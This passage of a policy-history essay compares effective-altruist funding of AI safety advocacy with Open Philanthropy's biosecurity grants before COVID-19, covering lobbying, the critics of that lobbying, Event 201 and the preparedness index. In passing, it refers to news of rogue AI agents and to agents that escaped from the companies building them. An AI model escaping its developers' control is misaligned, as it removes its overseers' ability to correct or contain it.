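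Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, told POLITICO that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided". He said many technologists disagreed with the effective altruists but had no funding or organisations to present another view. Another researcher complained that Washington had skipped asking whether there was a risk at all, and had started to assume there was one because the same people kept saying so. Several critics spoke anonymously because they feared losing grants, a sign of how much one funder mattered in so small a field. Their anonymity also makes their accounts harder to check.

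The report establishes that the network existed and had access, and the executive order is good evidence that it had influence. The report explains much less well why Washington became interested. As in Weiss-Blatt's account, the money came years before the interest. Samuel Hammond, an ally of the effective altruists, told POLITICO that they had begun building their policy network nearly ten years earlier, when the subject "wasn't on anyone's radar". Once a policy window opened, the network had a large advantage, as both its admirers and its critics should expect from Kingdon's theory.

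Access to lawmakers did not guarantee their agreement. Representative Ted Lieu, whom the Future of Life Institute was lobbying to restrict open-source models, told POLITICO he was not sure AI posed such threats. Schumer said some experts in the room dismissed the worry and others did not, and that the risk was too severe to ignore. Congress passed no general law on AI safety that year or the next.

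The critics have a better case when they argue that the network displaced other subjects. Lieu said that very few of the people who came to him wanted to regulate facial recognition because of its racial bias. With so much funding on one side, an alarmed Congress was likely to hear more about extinction than about bias, regardless of which deserved more attention. Supporters of the early strategy who count this as a success also have to accept responsibility for the neglected subjects.

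### A story that suits the companies

Other critics think the companies themselves spread the story. In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and presenting its founders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Journalists then treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on whether it will kill everyone. Ball wants journalists to question how these people came to count as experts, instead of arguing about probabilities.

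That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage. A researcher who trains language models has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous one. But Ball's own history is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry imposed the story. He names Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hawking's warnings and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, none of which came from an AI company. Turing gave a similar warning in 1951. The companies took up an existing story and gave it a much larger audience.

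Ball also asks why Coxon's posts had such an effect when the claims were old. He suggests that they may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about the pace of change. If so, the industry's storytelling depended on a receptive public, which the technology had helped to create. People also don't simply defer to the companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost as many feared for human survival.

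In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because the calls for a slowdown came as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She also mentions that AI shares fell during the alarm. This is evidence against the cruder theory that the warnings were advertising for investors, but it does not weaken her own argument.

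Pew found that people became more worried about jobs between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that talk of extinction did not distract the public from other harms. In Quinnipiac's September survey, after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Lennard could answer that the agenda of the powerful is what matters. Her case is stronger there, because an executive who discusses human survival with a president has less time to discuss water use with a town council. None of this explains why the companies' warnings had so little effect on the White House in 2025.

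### Underrating governments

Some people in the field draw a different lesson from 2023. They think the most pessimistic among them gave up on governments too early. A researcher then at OpenAI argued that people take the risk seriously roughly in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI. On this view, the interest seen in 2023 could not have come before ChatGPT, but the pessimists should have foreseen that it might come eventually. The same researcher thought policy specialists in Washington later made the opposite mistake by being too cautious about saying publicly that AI might take over.

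Another member of the community admitted they had believed that no development would ever alarm people enough to change the politics. After chatbots did, this person concluded that Yudkowsky's confident statements about how the world works deserved less trust when he gave no clear argument for them.

This criticism applies to decisions as well as forecasts. An organisation that expects governments to ignore the danger until it is too late will not write draft laws or train officials, so it will have nothing ready when what Kingdon calls a policy window opens. MIRI turned to policy only in 2023 and said the public's interest had surprised it, while the governance researchers who left FHI had been preparing since 2017. Given what anyone could know in 2017, neither approach was obviously right. But preparing took little effort compared with the harm of missing a window, so a modest chance that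 governments would listen was enough to justify it.

Some of the pessimists had a better reason for staying out: they knew of no policy worth recommending. They disliked seeing idealistic young people seek positions of power with no clear idea of what to do there. One can defend a plan to gain influence now and find good policies later, but the policies have to be found before the opportunity to use them passes. In 2023 the field could offer governments tests for dangerous abilities and reporting rules for large models, but it had no agreed plan for what a government should do if a model failed the tests.

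One reply to the criticism was that it was too early to say how pessimistic people should have been, because governments might still do something disastrous. The retreat of 2025 gave that reply some support, but the accord of 2026 weakened it, though the companies' commitments are voluntary.

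## Biosecurity field-building before COVID-19

Open Philanthropy started funding both AI safety and biosecurity in 2015, before most people worried about either danger. Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous diseases, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The funder used much the same reasoning and kinds of grants in both fields. The COVID-19 pandemic came five years later, sooner than powerful AI, and matched the funder's warning more closely than AI did. Yet people who admire the funder's foresight about AI seldom mention its biosecurity work.

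### The higher priority in 2015

Early that year, Open Philanthropy ranked the global catastrophes it might help prevent. It put biosecurity first and AI in a second group with geomagnetic storms and geoengineering. The staff thought pandemics were the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". Governments spent heavily on biosecurity but private donors gave little, so a donor might improve how governments used far larger sums. Some of the work would help against both natural and engineered outbreaks, so part of the benefit would show early.

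The first grant was $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former American politicians and officials led by Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge. The evidence about the grant's counterfactual impact is unusually good. By February 2015 the panel had raised only about $125,000 of its $570,000 budget, had postponed a meeting, and expected to suspend its work. Open Philanthropy guessed that without more money the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and published a limited report.

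Much larger grants followed, mostly to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington charity concerned with weapons of mass destruction, received several more, including money for what Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* describes as an index of how well at least 194 countries were prepared. (Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.)

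| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel | $300,000 | Meetings and a report on American policy |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins center | $16 million | Three years of mostly unrestricted support |
| February 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $476,859 | Planning the index |
| October 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $6 million | Its biosecurity programme |
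| July 2018 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $3,556,773 | Creating the index |
| November 2018 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $1,904,942 | Work on catastrophic biological risks |
| October 2019 | Johns Hopkins center | $19.1 million | Three more years of support |

These seven grants total about $47 million. About three-quarters of that went to the Johns Hopkins center, which would have existed without them. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) estimated that the first grant would raise the center's yearly budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Open Philanthropy also wanted to free the center from government contracts, which took up its leaders' time and made it harder to give the government candid advice.

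The staff saw the plan's main weakness in 2015, when they wrote that there was a strong possibility that nobody would carry out the panel's recommendations, since a similar report in 2011 had apparently changed little. Two years later they noted that the Johns Hopkins center had influenced policy around the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, but they saw less clear evidence that it had done so since. They blamed this partly on the government's fading interest, which a grant to a think tank could do little to change.

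Funding biosecurity before COVID-19 looks like at least as sound a bet as the one on AI, given what anyone could know at the time. Pandemics had happened before, and the main grantee had almost 20 years of published work, so nobody had to rely on a forecast based on private conversations.

### Ready by January 2020

In September 2019, the Johns Hopkins center published a study of the world's readiness for a dangerous new respiratory disease, according to *Annual Report 2019* (Miller, 2020). The researchers warned that short incubation periods and spread by people without symptoms could leave very little time to stop an outbreak.

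On 18 October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Event 201, an exercise in which 15 leaders from business, government and public health responded to an imaginary pandemic. The cause was a new coronavirus, modelled largely on SARS, that passed from pigs to people, spread through people with mild symptoms, and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The players included the head of China's disease control agency and a senior official from the American one. According to the center, Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. It had also paid for an earlier one, Clade X, after which the center (2018) called for a national plan to use all American hospitals and clinics in a catastrophic pandemic.

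Six days after Event 201, the center and its partners released the index. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and they concluded that no country was fully prepared. On 17 January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations from Event 201, including bigger international stockpiles and more capacity to make vaccines quickly.

Event 201, a pandemic exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, resembled later events more closely than any forecast about AI did. But the center's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*, published on 24 January 2020, said that the exercise was not a prediction and that its imaginary virus differed from the real one. The resemblance led people to question the center rather than credit it, and the British fact-checkers at Full Fact later had to explain that people could learn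 little about COVID-19 from the exercise.

### How much the preparation helped

Miller quotes a letter in which the center's directors say that their earlier work let them react quickly and that they are proud of their team's contribution. They also thank Open Philanthropy, which funded the center, so this is a grantee's assessment of its own work.

Others were less impressed by the center's advice. In a lecture posted at the end of February 2020, one of its physicians said that no country could contain the virus and that masks for the general public would be going overboard. A donors' adviser later reviewed the center's advice and found that its experts had recommended against home-made masks in early March, then reversed themselves by the end of the month. One of the seven January recommendations was to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, though several countries that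 closed their borders early avoided major outbreaks that year.

People who knew the center replied that it should be compared with other expert bodies, most of which said the same things or worse. One of these defenders, who had worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, remembered the center's director, Tom Inglesby, calling in January for a huge effort to make more protective equipment. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the grants had strengthened a center whose views on masks and borders at first mostly matched those of other expert bodies.

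The index has a similar problem. It gave its two highest scores to the United States and Britain, which then handled the first year of the pandemic badly. It could measure whether a country had a plan and had rehearsed it, but not whether ministers would use it.

The center also got credit for work it had not done. In the same discussion, someone praised it for the online map of COVID-19 cases that much of the world consulted in 2020, but another reader pointed out that a different group at Johns Hopkins had made it.

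Robert Kadlec was the clearest case of personal influence. He directed the Blue Ribbon panel when Open Philanthropy first considered supporting it, then left for a job in the Senate. From 2017 he ran the federal office for emergency health preparedness, which soon took over the national stockpile of medical supplies. An AI safety group that placed someone in a comparable position would consider it a great success. But the stockpile had far too few masks in 2020, because the government had never properly replaced those it used in the 2009 flu pandemic.

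Open Philanthropy was unsure what its general biosecurity funding had achieved. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky said one would hope it had really helped, but that whether it had was still "TBD". He was prouder of a grant made during the pandemic, about $1 million to 1Day Sooner, which represented people willing to be deliberately infected in trials that would test vaccines faster. He thought the group had played a major part in getting those trials approved, but ordinary trials finished first.

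Karnofsky added that COVID-19 had not changed his view of the programme much, because it was aimed at even worse pandemics. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs it, has since told 80,000 Hours that COVID-19 was in a "dangerous sweet spot", deadly enough to kill many people but not deadly enough to make governments do whatever it took. The argument that the programme was aimed at worse pandemics covers only part of the spending. Under the 2017 grant, the Johns Hopkins center planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophes and two-thirds on general preparedness, which was meant for events like COVID-19.

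### After the emergency

For a while, the pandemic seemed likely to give biosecurity the kind of boost that ChatGPT later gave AI safety. Private funding grew at first. Effective Giving, another donor group, made more than $30 million in grants in 2021, mainly for biosecurity, according to Hear This Idea (2022). In 2022, President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic.

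Congress provided very little of that. It created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but let parts of the country's main preparedness law expire in September 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration left that office without staff, began withdrawing from the World Health Organization (WHO) and cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had ended the emergency. The WHO's other members adopted a pandemic agreement that May, but left its hardest part, sharing virus samples and vaccines, for later.

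Biosecurity also lost private funding when Bankman-Fried's collapse removed one large donor and others withdrew. Open Philanthropy stayed, and its programme had given away hundreds of millions of dollars by the time of Snyder-Beattie's interview. But its 2023 grant to the Johns Hopkins center was $10 million over three years, about half the 2019 figure. Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. AI safety, which had been the lower priority in 2015, had about 1,100 people by 2025. The gap is large, although the two counts are not equivalent because the first excludes the many more people who work on ordinary biosecurity.

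Some grantees say much the same. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) write that the world was "woefully unprepared" for COVID-19 and call the pandemic a warning shot. Jaime Yassif was the Open Philanthropy officer behind the first Johns Hopkins grant before moving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Lieberman was more positive, telling HSToday that his panel, by then a permanent commission, had made "tremendous progress" with its recommendations.

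### Two standards of success

Soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the early biosecurity work had led to some meaningful accomplishments, but that the global response to COVID-19 was "deeply suboptimal" and most of the necessary reforms had not followed. A few months later, his letter for Coefficient Giving listed AI safety among the organisation's biggest wins but mentioned pandemic preparedness only among its current plans.

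In the article, he judges the two programmes by different standards. He counts AI safety as a success because the field has grown enormously and can better meet the demands of companies and policymakers, but he counts biosecurity as a disappointment because governments responded badly and did not reform. Biosecurity would look much better if he judged it by the field's growth and influence, since by 2020 the Johns Hopkins center had more staff, a formal role advising the WHO and constant attention from journalists. To judge AI safety by government response and reform, he would have to consider a revoked executive order, some voluntary commitments and AI agents that escaped from the companies building them.

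Part of the contrast between the two fields comes from how they are measured. The rest is real, because AI safety has kept gaining people, money and prominence, while political support for pandemic preparedness has shrunk.

### Why the aftermaths differed

If an early warning followed by a shock were enough to vindicate a strategy, the biosecurity grants made before COVID-19 would be vindicated. Anyone who thinks they were not has to argue either that the biosecurity strategy was worse than the AI safety strategy or that what happened after the pandemic began depended on something other than strategy.

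Open Philanthropy's biosecurity strategy may have been somewhat worse than its AI safety strategy. It entered AI safety when the field was tiny and trained many of the people who later worked in it. In biosecurity it mostly enlarged existing organisations, in an area where governments spent far more than it could. When the pandemic came, ministers turned to their own health agencies, and a think tank was one of thousands of sources of advice. Britain in 2023 had no comparable profession to consult about dangerous AI models, so a few dozen prepared people had much more influence. But this difference reflects the two fields as much as the quality of Open Philanthropy's choices, and Open Philanthropy knew in 2015 that biosecurity already received a lot of government money.

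Health experts also had to ask the public for painful sacrifices. Within weeks of the outbreak, governments were closing schools and businesses on their advice, and in the United States attitudes to masks and vaccines soon split along party lines. AI safety advocates have so far asked a handful of companies to slow down or submit to tests, which has no effect most voters would notice. Their popularity has therefore not been tested by similar demands on the public.

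People then grew tired of the subject. Inglesby described "COVID fatigue" in government, where officials had little interest in COVID-19 and even less in anything bigger. The people who warned of a pandemic have to keep others interested after it ends. With AI, by contrast, companies have released more capable systems every few months, and the growing industry has hired safety researchers and made new donors rich.

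The timing supports this last explanation. Parts of the American preparedness law lapsed about three and a half years after the pandemic began. AI safety was also losing political ground in the retreat of 2025, within three years of ChatGPT's release. About three years after their first shocks, then, the two fields looked fairly similar. AI safety had a second shock in the summer of 2026, while biosecurity has not had another on the scale of the pandemic.

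Two cases, AI safety and biosecurity, cannot establish which difference between them mattered most. Even four differences, each either present or absent, could combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only two of them. The cases also aren't independent, since one funder chose both and some of the same people worked on both. Snyder-Beattie came to biosecurity from FHI, where nearly everyone else focused on AI.

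The comparison between biosecurity and AI is still a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. People who think any group warning about AI would have risen with the technology have to explain why those who had warned about pandemics gained so little from one that killed millions. The best answer is that AI kept advancing, which again gives most of the credit to the technology. People who treat the AI grants as proof of exceptional foresight should praise the biosecurity grants at least as much, because the same people made them for similar reasons and the warning came true within five years. Few of them do, which suggests that they are giving more credit to what happened after the shock than to the earlier judgment.
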